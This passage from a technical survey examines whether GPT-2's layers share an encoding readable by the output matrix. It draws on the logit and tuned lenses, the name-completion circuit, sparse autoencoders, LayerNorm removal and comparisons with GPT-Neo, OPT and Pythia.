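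A poor score in this test isn't evidence against a shared encoding either. Layer 20 might be able to read the state at layer 5 and still be no substitute for layer 5, because it does a different job. Lad and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 XL when they compared each layer's output before and after a swap. The attention and MLP parts largely kept writing in their usual directions after being moved, but in the second half of the network the MLPs' outputs were nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. Such layers can be moved even if other layers can't replace them, and the interchangeability version of the claim requires only that they can use the state.

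Depth also affects the results. Garcia found that only one of 11 pairs of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 small was below 0.10, compared with 42 of 47 in GPT-2 XL. A deeper model can divide its work into smaller steps, which makes neighbouring layers look more alike even if the first and last layers differ just as much.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names ("detokenization"). The next layers build features of the text's meaning without getting much closer to predicting the next token ("feature engineering"). From about halfway, many neurons together turn these features into candidate words ("prediction ensembling"). The last layers remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence ("residual sharpening").

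Their evidence for the first stage is that attention in early layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. For the later stages, they counted neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Neurons that raise scores appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth, while neurons that lower scores are most common at the very end.

But they identify these neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the output matrix, so a neuron that promoted "mat" in some other encoding wouldn't count. The logit lens, which they use to show that the first half makes little progress towards a prediction, has the same limitation. The change at the midpoint could therefore be in content, as they propose, or in encoding.

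Garcia's replacement scores, which don't involve reading any middle state through the output matrix, support a boundary near the middle of the 24-layer GPT-2. Layers 3 to 12 form one group and layers 13 to 23 another, with larger distances between the groups than within them. These scores also don't show whether the groups differ in content or in encoding.

### How GPT-2 small completes a name

Following one piece of information from layer to layer avoids some of this ambiguity. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

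They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. (Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which choose separately which positions to attend to, and each adds its own vector to the stream.) The main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last position, four heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up this record and write a signal to avoid the first "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads, with S for the subject, John.
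3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the Name Mover Heads, use the signal when they choose where to attend. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the last position.

The second and third steps affect the logits in different ways. A head has a direct effect if its output reaches the output matrix without passing through another head, and an indirect effect if it changes what later heads do. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output along one route through the network with its output from a sentence with unrelated names, and held the other heads at their original outputs. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The Name Mover Heads raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John", and two other heads lowered it. The S-Inhibition Heads affect the logits mainly by changing what the Name Mover Heads attend to.

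The output matrix can read what the Name Mover Heads write. The more one of these heads attends to a name, the larger its output's projection onto that name's vector in the output matrix, with a correlation above 0.81.

Another test gives rare evidence that distant layers of GPT-2 small are compatible. Wang and colleagues took the state of a name token right after the first MLP, applied a Name Mover Head's copying weights, and read the result with the final LayerNorm and output matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads in layers 9 and 10 can therefore extract a name from a state eight or nine layers earlier than their usual input, although the test covers only names and only the copying weights.

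### Signals that only later layers use

The S-Inhibition Heads write a signal about which name to avoid, rather than a predicted word. Part of the signal identifies the name itself, but a larger part concerns its position. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position part, the average lead of "Mary" over "John" fell from 3.55 logits to −0.99, so "John" scored higher. When they randomized only the name part, the lead was still 2.45.

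In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that each of these heads carries most of its signal in one or two directions of the 768-dimensional stream. They replaced one head's output with a vector along a single direction and varied its size. Moving the vector one way shifted a Name Mover Head's attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second, whatever the names were.

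The residual stream thus carries both predictions for the output matrix and instructions for later layers. Nearly every direction in the stream changes some logits, so a lens also converts the instructions into scores over words, but those scores may be unrelated to what the instructions do. The unembedding matrix is only one of many components that read the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) treats it this way in a map of possible connections between a model's parts. The other components can depend heavily on very small parts of the stream. Deleting two dimensions destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated text in six models, the smallest with 124 million parameters.

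A signal from layer 7 can reach layer 9 only if layer 8 leaves it in a form that layer 9 can read. The circuit is therefore evidence that the layers share an encoding for particular directions, including some that don't stand for words. It also shows why an early reading may lack the right answer, since "Mary" reaches the last position mainly through heads in layers 9 and 10. A reading there after layer 8 may be accurate even if it doesn't favour "Mary".

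### Parts that take over for missing ones

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads in the same circuit, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Like Lad and colleagues, they suspect that dropout is the cause. A small loss after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted part contributed little.

The MLPs show a similar pattern. GPT-2 small could still complete the names after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later ones.

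Deletion can also exaggerate a layer's importance. Setting an output to zero removes its average value, which later layers may rely on as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they substituted averages, while Lad and colleagues used zeros. Some of the damage in the deletion tests may therefore come from removing a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

### What LayerNorm does to direct contributions

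Direct effects would be easy to calculate if the final LayerNorm always divided by the same number. Each part's output, multiplied by the output matrix, would give its exact contribution to every logit, and the logit lens would show a running subtotal. Researchers often calculate contributions this way, holding the divisor at its value for the complete state. The true direct effect of an output $c$ is

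$$\mathrm{LN}_f[h_L]\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}_f[h_L-c]\,W_U$$

and here the divisor changes when we remove $c$. (Unlike Wang and colleagues' direct effect, this one also excludes routes through later MLPs.)

For example, suppose the final state is (3, 4), where the first coordinate gives the score of "Mary" and the second that of "John". Suppose also, for simplicity, that LayerNorm only divides by the vector's length, which is 5. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.8. Removing a head's output of (0, 4) leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the score of "Mary" rises to 1. The head therefore lowered the score of "Mary" by 0.4, although it wrote nothing in that direction. A calculation that keeps the divisor fixed at 5 would put the head's effect on that score at zero.

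Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, trained GPT-2 small to work with fixed divisors. Fixing them all at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim fixed them one at a time and let the model adapt in between, using about 500 million tokens of training. The final loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

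Baroni and colleagues later extended the method to GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, fixing the divisors cut the error in the calculated contributions of attention heads from 49% to zero. The algebra guarantees zero error once the divisors are fixed, but the error in the original model is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a lens reading as a precise sum of contributions. Extra training alone didn't reduce the error, which was 58% in a model that had the extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

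The exact contributions describe the modified model. GPT-2 can't use fixed divisors without further training, and Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about one model apply to the other.

Removing LayerNorm also revealed effects that direct contributions don't capture. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium. These neurons have large weights but shift all logits by about the same amount, which has almost no effect after softmax. They change the prediction by lengthening the state, so LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number and the prediction becomes less confident. Replacing their activity with its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the modified model, where the divisors were fixed. The modified model was also overconfident.

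Removing LayerNorm didn't make indirect effects any easier to estimate. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates them by multiplying a change in a hidden state by the gradient of the output instead of running the model again. On the name-completion sentences, its errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm. The remaining layers are still nonlinear, so even an exact account of what the S-Inhibition Heads add to the logits wouldn't show how they influence the heads that write "Mary".

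## Whether single features and weights keep their meaning across layers

In GPT-2 small, the name-completion circuit relies on a few directions that distant layers use in compatible ways. To see how common such directions are, we can look at the individual parts of a hidden state, such as vectors stored in the model's weights or directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from many hidden states. Many of these give a sensible list of words when multiplied by the output matrix, even in early layers, but this is weaker evidence for a shared space than it seems.

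### Turning a weight vector into a list of words

Each neuron in an MLP has its own output vector, which Geva and colleagues call a value vector. Leaving out biases, the MLP adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

to the stream, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ its value vector. The activation depends on the text, but the value vector doesn't. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them.

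Multiplying $v_i$ by the output matrix gives one score per token. Suppose the score of "coffee" is 0.5 and the neuron's activation is 4. The neuron then adds 2 to the logit of "coffee", which multiplies the word's probability relative to a token with a score of zero by about 7.4 (ignoring the final LayerNorm). A different positive activation changes the amounts added to the logits but not their order, so a single ranked list of tokens describes the vector in every text. One value vector in GPT-2 small has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list, and another has "which", "whose" and "whom".

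The list describes the vector's direct effect on the logits. It doesn't tell us what later layers do with the vector.

### How readable the lists are

Geva and colleagues picked ten value vectors at random from each layer of GPT-2 small and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. The students did the same for complete MLP outputs and for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

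| What the students judged | Top tokens that fit a concept | Excluding common words and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 16% | – |
| Complete MLP outputs | 46% | 11.8% |

These shares count tokens, not vectors. On average, about 11 of a value vector's top 30 tokens fit some concept, but that could mean that every vector's list has a loose pattern or that only a third of the lists have a clear one. The share varies from 20% to 65% between layers. With ten vectors per layer, a single vector can change its layer's share by up to ten percentage points, so the differences between layers are uncertain.

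The random vectors also produced patterns, which covered about five tokens per list. Related words tend to have similar vectors in GPT-2's embedding table, so a direction near one of them is near others too. People can also find a theme in almost any list. The value vectors differ more clearly from the random ones on concepts based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. The students may have missed some patterns, since they saw rare words and fragments of words without context.

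The low figure for complete MLP outputs counts against the idea that layers pass information to each other as words. A layer adds the weighted sum of its value vectors, and that sum is usually much harder to read than the individual vectors.

The lists do predict some behaviour. Geva and colleagues chose ten value vectors that promote words like "safe" and "thank" and kept them active while GPT-2 continued prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. However, a vector that directly raises the score of "thank" could have this effect even if no later layer used it.

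### Weights that read from the stream

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this method to the weights that take information out of the stream, mostly in the 24-layer GPT-2. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product between its input and another learned vector, its key. Multiplying the key by the embedding table shows which token vectors would activate the neuron most. For an attention head, they combined the weights that extract information and the weights that write it back into one matrix $W_{VO}$. The score

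$$w_i\,W_{VO}\,w_j^{\top}$$

then estimates how much attending to token $i$ promotes token $j$.

They picked a few of the model's 384 heads by hand and found pairs of words related by gender, geography or spelling. This shows that such heads exist but not how common they are. For MLP neurons there is a count. In about 5% of them, the top 100 tokens for the key and for the value vector overlap by at least 15 tokens. Two random lists would share 0.2 tokens on average, so chance can't explain this, but 5% is still a small minority. (A neuron can also be meaningful without any overlap, for example if it detects "Barack" and promotes "Obama".)

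Dar and colleagues also trained the last three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Changes to weights that read from the stream often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to weights that write to it did not. This may be because a classifier had replaced the output matrix, so the last layers no longer had to write in a form that predicts words.

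Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, projected the vectors that attention produces onto the vocabulary while the 24-layer GPT-2 completed factual sentences such as "The capital of Norway is". They measured how many of the top 50 tokens two vectors share. A head's result shared almost no tokens with the output of its attention block until they multiplied it by the head's output weights. After this multiplication, the overlap was low in the first four to six layers, then increased with depth before dropping somewhat in the final layers.

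Queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, shared almost no top tokens with each other. Katz and Belinkov suggest that heads may have learned to associate unrelated words, or that these vectors belong to a different space. The second explanation would not be surprising, because queries and keys never enter the residual stream. If it is correct, the vocabulary interpretation would apply only to what the layers add to the stream, not to how they determine where to attend.

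A list of top words can also miss what a head does or what a layer receives. In the name-completion task, one head in GPT-2 small puts "Mary" at the very bottom of its ranking, so its top 30 tokens don't show what it does. Each layer's own LayerNorm can also change the top-ranked words before the layer uses the state. At layer 15, the ten highest-ranked tokens in the average state include "the", "not" and "a", but after the layer's first LayerNorm, words like "subsidiaries" and "downtown" have replaced them. A direction can therefore stay fixed in the stream and still reach different layers with different strengths.

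### Following features from layer to layer

A value vector belongs to one neuron, but a layer can spread a piece of information over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders look for the combined directions. They approximate each hidden state as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and only a few of the strengths $a_i$ are above zero. These directions are usually called features. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, a set that Joseph Bloom released in 2024, contains 12 autoencoders for GPT-2 small's residual stream, with about 25,000 features each. Training used 300 million tokens.

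We can apply the output matrix to these features too, and sort them by how their token scores are distributed. If nearly all of a feature's scores are close to zero and a few are very high, the feature promotes a narrow group of tokens. Many features in GPT-2 small promote or suppress a recognizable group.

We could test whether a feature keeps its direction by finding its closest match in the next layer's autoencoder. The match's cosine would have to exceed about 0.15, which is typically the best we would get by chance from 25,000 random directions in 768 dimensions. A poor match doesn't necessarily mean the direction changed, because separately trained autoencoders can divide the same information differently. One might learn a single feature for fruit while the other learns separate features for apples and pears.

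*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* avoids this problem by training one autoencoder on the states from all layers, so that every feature has the same direction at every depth. The possible outcomes are:

| What happens in the model | What the shared autoencoder finds |
|---|---|
| Information keeps its direction | The same feature is active at several layers |
| Information changes direction | Different features are active at different layers |
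| Information exists at one depth only | A feature is active at one layer |

Across many texts, individual features were active at several layers, which suggests that different layers use some of the same directions. But for any single token, a feature tended to be active at only one layer. For example, a feature might be active at layer 3 in one text and at layer 8 in another, without staying active from layer 3 to layer 8 in either. This is surprising because the skip connection should preserve whatever a layer has written.

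The short activity could come from a change of encoding or from later layers erasing the information. The information could also keep its direction and size in the stream but become small relative to the growing states, until an autoencoder that allows only a few active features drops it. The feature would then seem to disappear even though the information was still there.

The same study tested the first explanation, that a different linear encoding at each layer hides persistent features, by converting the states with tuned-lens translators before they entered the autoencoder. If the explanation were right, this should have made more features active at several layers, but it didn't clearly do so. This is evidence against re-encoding as the main cause, although a tuned lens also predicts later computation and so isn't a pure change of coordinates.

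The study includes GPT-2 small, but these are general patterns across several models, so we can't infer from them what share of GPT-2's features keep their direction. Features were more often active at several layers in larger models, whose neighbouring layers also have more similar states.

### Subspaces for words, position and topic

A model may need more than one direction to represent some information. For example, it could reserve a group of dimensions for the identity of the current token, which has 50,257 possible values. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) looked for such groups in GPT-2 small without specifying in advance what they should contain.

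The method rotates the states at one layer and divides the new coordinates into subspaces. It chooses the rotation that brings each state as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. To see why this works, suppose a state encodes one of ten words and one of ten positions. A subspace that contains only the word has ten possible values, so a close neighbour is easy to find. A subspace that mixes the two can have 100 values, and its points are typically further apart. During training, the method also merges subspaces that share a lot of information.

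To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn searched about a million states for those that point in nearly the same direction within it, then looked at what the texts those states came from had in common. For one occurrence of "a", the state after the fifth layer had separate subspaces for the current token ("a"), the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licences and permission). Each of these subspaces had the same role in other texts. Some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

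They also swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between texts, testing five pieces of information from known GPT-2 circuits. If a single subspace holds a piece of information, swapping that subspace should produce nearly all the effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when one dominates. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for groups of sparse-autoencoder features and 0.21 for a random rotation. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. They chose their method's settings using the same tests, which may have inflated its score somewhat.

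This is good evidence that GPT-2 keeps different kinds of information in separate subspaces within a layer. It also helps explain how the current token can remain available after the logit lens stops ranking it first. But Huang and Hahn leave connecting subspaces across layers to future work, so we don't know whether the current-token subspace at layer 5 spans the same directions as the one at layer 10.

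### Features that act through later layers

Many features in early layers give meaningless word lists. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, argue that this is often because the logit lens measures only a feature's direct effect, while much of its influence passes through later layers. They estimate both together by calculating how the last hidden state responds to a small change along the feature's direction $d$:

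$$\mathrm{scores}(d)=\left(\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}\,d\right)W_U$$

They tested 100 features from each layer of GPT-2 small. For each one, they strengthened the feature while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. They then checked how many of these each method had in its own top 25:

| Method | Tokens correctly predicted |
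|---|---|
| Logit lens | 12.6% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% |
| Query Lens | 15.2% |

Random guessing would get 0.05%, so the direct reading contains information about a feature's effect. But it recovers only about three of the 25 tokens, and Query Lens recovers about four. The measure is strict, since a token that already ranks near the top can't rise much further. All the methods are less accurate for features far from the output, where Query Lens has its largest relative advantage.

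This test put the tuned lens at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues add its learned constant to each feature's direction. The constant is meant to correct a complete hidden state, and it biases the output toward the same tokens for every feature in a layer. Leaving it out would test more fairly whether the translator's matrix helps.

Query Lens and the Jacobian lens use similar derivatives, but Query Lens applies the derivative only to a change in the state, whereas the Jacobian lens applies it to the entire state. This difference may explain why Query Lens succeeded even though the Jacobian lens did much worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 small.

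Lee and colleagues found a much bigger difference on the input side. An autoencoder uses a second direction to detect each feature in a hidden state. In GPT-2 small, comparing this direction with the embedding table identified only 7.8% of the tokens that strongly activate a feature. Taking the earlier layers into account raised this to 39.3%. Many features therefore respond to particular words, but the embedding table alone isn't enough to identify those words. The earlier layers change the form of the information or combine it with something else before it reaches the feature.

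In Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, including later layers improved the predictions at layer 7 but worsened them at layer 22. Near the output, the direct effect dominates, and the derivatives mostly add noise. This fits the view that the output matrix is a good guide to a feature's role only in the last layers, although Lee and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for GPT-2.

They also propose that each layer reads the stream through its own small subspace. To test this in GPT-2 small, they fitted maps from features to later layers' responses, and found that two maps to the same layer overlap much more than two maps to different layers. But they measured overlap between the spaces spanned by the maps' outputs, which show where a layer writes its response. To test where a layer reads, they would need to compare the input directions the maps respond to.

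### From readable directions to a vocabulary space

Dar and colleagues suggest that we can view transformers as operating in the space of vocabulary items. In one sense we always can, because a hidden state's scores for all 50,257 tokens together determine the state (leaving LayerNorm aside). But scores computed with random token vectors would also determine it, as long as the vectors span the space, so this property is not evidence that GPT-2 organizes its states by words.

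Dar and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using the vocabulary to translate between two models. They converted states from the 24-layer GPT-2 into vocabulary scores, then converted those scores into states for GPT-2 small. They fed these states to the last three layers of the small model, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Three of 11 runs reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and only with states from the larger model's top layers. The vocabulary can carry some information from one model to the other without a fitted map, but unreliably and only near the output.

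Another difficulty is that some features don't correspond to words. A feature for a plural subject might promote "are" and "were", so its list would be readable but would show the feature's effect rather than what it represents. A feature for position 118 needn't favour any sensible group of words. The output matrix would still produce a top 30 for it, and a reader who expected a concept might see one in it. So a claim about the whole space needs randomly chosen features and judges who don't know which lists come from real features. It would also need a way to count features that have a clear role but no word for it, such as checking which texts activate them.

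## Why GPT-2 reads more clearly than other models

A residual stream is not enough to make a transformer's middle layers readable. On several models that have one and are designed almost the same way as GPT-2, the logit lens gives useless readings, and it fails in two different ways.

### Two kinds of failure

GPT-Neo is a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built as an alternative to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* about a new notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues report that the lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a LessWrong post about the name-completion task, reported that every layer before the last in the smallest GPT-Neo gave extremely unlikely tokens, while some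 layers of the larger versions were partly interpretable. The same commenter got decent readings from GPT-2 at several sizes.

Belrose and colleagues found a different problem in Meta's OPT-125M and in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. In more than half their layers, the lens's top token is often the input token. For example, after "The cat sat on the", the top token would be "the".

This second failure is only weak evidence against a shared encoding. The output matrix can read these states, but it ranks the current word first. When a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the skip connection produces this result by default until some layer moves the current word out of first place. GPT-2 mostly does this in its first block. Gemma-2-2B, from another family with a shared table, does it several layers later, as does OPT-125M.

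GPT-Neo's unlikely tokens are neither the current word nor a plausible next one, so they are better evidence that the output matrix can't read the states.

### GPT-Neo's constant and its last block

Part of GPT-Neo's problem is that the lens favours certain tokens whatever the text is. Belrose and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differs from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

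The comments on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggest where such a constant could come from. In the 125M model, the token vectors have an average length of 11.4, but the average of all the vectors has a length of 11. Nearly everything in them is the same for every token. Call this shared part $c$ and write each token's vector as $w_i = c + e_i$. If we apply the output matrix to the starting state of token $j$, ignoring LayerNorm and the position vector, token $i$ scores

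$$w_i\cdot w_j = c\cdot w_j + e_i\cdot c + e_i\cdot e_j$$

The first term is the same for every $i$, so softmax cancels it. The second is a fixed list of scores that doesn't depend on the input. The third carries the information about the input token and is usually largest when $i = j$. Each $e_i$ has a length of about 3, so the third term is about 9 for the correct token. But the second term also reaches 9 for any token whose $e_i$ has a cosine of only 0.27 with $c$. One commenter found that this reading returns the input token almost perfectly in GPT-2, but always returns the same token in GPT-Neo.

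The skip connection carries $c$ into later states unless some layer cancels it, so a reading can be nonsense even if every layer encodes words in the same directions. The commenter who reported the repeated token had earlier made a stronger claim based on the lens's failures, that GPT-Neo's stream is in a "totally wacky basis" until the last layer. We could separate the two explanations by adding a learned constant to each layer's state before reading it, without a learned matrix. If the readings became sensible, the basis would not be the problem.

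nostalgebraist's notebook tried another repair, which keeps the last block:

$$\mathrm{LN}_f\big[h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big]\,W_U$$

According to nostalgebraist, this variant helps dramatically with some models, but Belrose and colleagues call it only partially successful on GPT-Neo. They tested it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, using the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The variant gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens, a translator they fitted, gave some earlier.

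The variant also tests whether states from different layers are interchangeable, because the last block has to work with a state from another depth. It apparently can do this with states from about layer 21 onward. GPT-Neo's upper layers may therefore share an encoding that the output matrix can't read until the last block has converted it. One commenter compares this block to GPT-2's first MLP, which acts almost as part of the embedding, so GPT-Neo's last block might act almost as part of the unembedding.

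### Testing the proposed explanations

BLOOM is a less direct comparison than the other models, since its vocabulary has more than 250,000 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-2's. The others differ in fewer respects:

| Model | Direct reading of the middle layers | Input and output matrices | LayerNorm | Training data | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Often sensible | Shared | Before each part | About 8 million web documents | 0.1 |
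| GPT-Neo | Mostly very unlikely tokens | Shared | Before each part | The Pile | 0 |
| OPT-125M | Often the current token | Shared | Before each part | Not fully public | 0.1, but 0 in attention |
| Pythia | No comparable failure reported | Separate | Before each part | The Pile | Apparently 0 |

The dropout rates for GPT-2 come from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Those for GPT-Neo come from its *GPT-Neo* page, which also describes the shared matrix. For OPT, Hugging Face lists the dropout rates and the position of LayerNorm, and its configuration page lists the shared matrix. These are default settings in code, so they are weaker evidence about the original training runs than training logs would be. The entry for Pythia is based on Lad and colleagues' suggestion that dropout explains why GPT-2 tolerates missing layers better.

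All four models have skip connections and normalize at the same points, so neither feature explains why GPT-2 reads more clearly. Sharing the embedding table isn't enough either, because GPT-Neo and OPT-125M also share theirs and fail.

It is harder to say whether sharing is necessary. Pythia is the best candidate for an untied model that the logit lens reads well. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used the plain logit lens to follow the answers of four sizes of Pythia on 16 classification tasks. But ranking a few possible answers is much easier than ranking a whole vocabulary, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens always had worse perplexity on Pythia than the tuned lens. Nobody seems to have shown that the logit lens reads an untied model as clearly as it reads GPT-2 on the same measure.

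The commenters on GPT-Neo propose dropout as the explanation. This is plausible because dropout randomly removes parts of a network's updates during training, which should make the network less likely to depend on one late block for an essential conversion. GPT-2 had dropout and GPT-Neo apparently didn't. Dropout isn't enough to ensure clear readings, since OPT-125M combines it with a shared table and still gives poor ones. But OPT-125M has the other kind of failure, so dropout might still prevent the kind seen in GPT-Neo.

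Some evidence also suggests that dropout isn't the only source of redundancy. One commenter gave GPT-Neo random tokens that repeated after ten positions and disabled attention heads that follow such repetitions. Disabling three of these heads lowered the loss when a fourth was active, but raised it when the fourth was disabled too. The three heads could therefore partly make up for the loss of the fourth, even though GPT-Neo was presumably trained without dropout. The commenter's impression is that this happens more in models trained with dropout.

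Training text probably doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, yet only GPT-Neo has a well-documented failure. The text could still be part of why GPT-2 reads more clearly, because no other model in the table was trained on OpenAI's dataset.

### What a shared matrix does to the early layers

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table for input and output and one with separate tables. When aligned by a fitted linear map, the shared table had an average cosine of 0.719 with the separate output table and 0.525 with the separate input table. In a new training run with a shared table, about 70% of the gradient reaching the table in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

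The shared table is thus mainly an output table that the first layer also has to use as its input. One might expect this to make early states easier to read, since they start in the output's own format. Lopardo and colleagues found the opposite with tuned lenses. These are the approximate KL divergences from the final distribution at the input state:

| Shared table | Bits | Separate tables | Bits |
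|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | Pythia-2.8B | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | Qwen3-8B | 12 |

The gaps narrow with depth, and in the last two pairs the curves start to converge around layer 10.

The larger gaps don't reliably measure what the models' states contain. Giving every token in GPT-Neo's vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most $\log_2 50{,}257$, or 15.6 bits, so a translator that scores 17 bits is worse than one that has learned nothing about the text. A well-fitted translator should at least learn the average frequencies of tokens. The translators for the tied models probably needed more training, which is itself a difference between the models.

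The OLMo pair is a cleaner comparison, though the two versions were trained on different editions of the same dataset, and each was trained only once. It suggests that sharing one table between input and output makes early states somewhat harder to translate. Because the comparison used fitted lenses, it doesn't show which version the plain logit lens reads better.

Separate input and output tables should at least prevent the failure seen in OPT-125M. The average cosine between a token's input and output vectors is 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so a starting vector that stays in the sum has no particular tendency to raise its own token's score.

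### Training every layer to be readable

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, made readability part of the training objective. They apply the same output matrix $W$ after every layer, compare each prediction with the correct answer $y$, and minimize a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(W h_l,\,y),\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2l}{L(L+1)}$$

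In a 12-layer model, the last layer gets about 15% of the weight and the first gets 1.3%. Ordinary training puts all the weight on the last layer. Another method, rewarding each state for pointing in the same direction as the last layer's state, helped only slightly.

They fine-tuned one copy of the 12-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with this objective and another with the ordinary objective. The first copy had higher accuracy and lower perplexity when they read its intermediate layers, and its top token settled at an earlier layer. It also produced more coherent and varied text from shallower layers. The method needs no extra output matrices. Giving each layer its own would increase GPT-2 small from about 117 million parameters to 542 million.

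The clearest figures on how making layers readable affects accuracy come from an image classifier with 12 layers. The ordinary version classified 80.28% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The version with readable layers got 77.96%, while stopping early often enough to run 1.36 times as fast. Some of that drop of 2.3 percentage points comes from stopping early. A model with a separate output matrix for each layer did about as well, at 78.32% and 1.42 times the speed.

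This shows that the architecture allows much more readable middle layers than ordinary training produces. It doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the objective also rewards each layer for computing the answer sooner. The language experiment is also less informative because it started from GPT-2, whose layers were already fairly readable; GPT-Neo would have been a harder test.

Jiang and colleagues think skip connections leave little rotation between layers. In ordinary image classifiers, they found that the cosine similarity between an image's states at two depths follows the same trend as CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Cosine similarity doesn't ignore them, so a large rotation between layers should have made the two trends differ. But the trends could still match despite a moderate rotation, and GPT-Neo's output matrix fails to read the model's earlier layers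 even though GPT-Neo has skip connections.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tried instead to make the parts of the model understandable. The models have the dimensions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and a width of 768. Each MLP unit combines two numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate whether A and B are present, and it responds either when both are present or when only A is. The values that attention moves between positions have a similar form. During training, penalties push these numbers towards 0 or 1 and keep them from getting stuck at one value.

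In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP numbers and 50% of the attention values are decisive switches that respond to the text. Oskin reports, from one training run per design, that the model matches the quality of a conventional model of the same size. Instability limits how much of the MLP can consist of such units, because late in training the model becomes unstable if too few units can fall back on an ordinary activation function.

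The logit lens still fails on GPT-2's middle layers, where its decoding accuracy is about 5% to 8%, compared with 30% to 36% for a tuned lens. For the sentence "It was the best of times, it was the", the logit lens shows the shift from "best" to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens finds "worst" in layer 3 and "opposite" in layer 5, though it might be adding some of this itself. Only 38.7% of the MLP numbers belong to units whose output the logit lens can turn into a recognizable category of words.

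Oskin's penalties control what a unit responds to but not its output weights, so training doesn't reward the model for writing in a form that the output matrix can read. An earlier attempt to force attention outputs into the vocabulary made heads write the same thing in every context. Jiang and colleagues avoid that problem by training the whole state to predict, without requiring each addition to be readable on its own.

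Faumi and Sumanathilaka's results imply that the lens finds the next word at roughly 7% to 19% of positions in layers 4 to 8 of GPT-2 small. Compared with Oskin's raw accuracies, this doesn't look like a dramatic exception, though the texts differ and the measures may too. The case for unusual clarity is stronger for GPT-2 XL and for token ranks than for exact matches in the small model.

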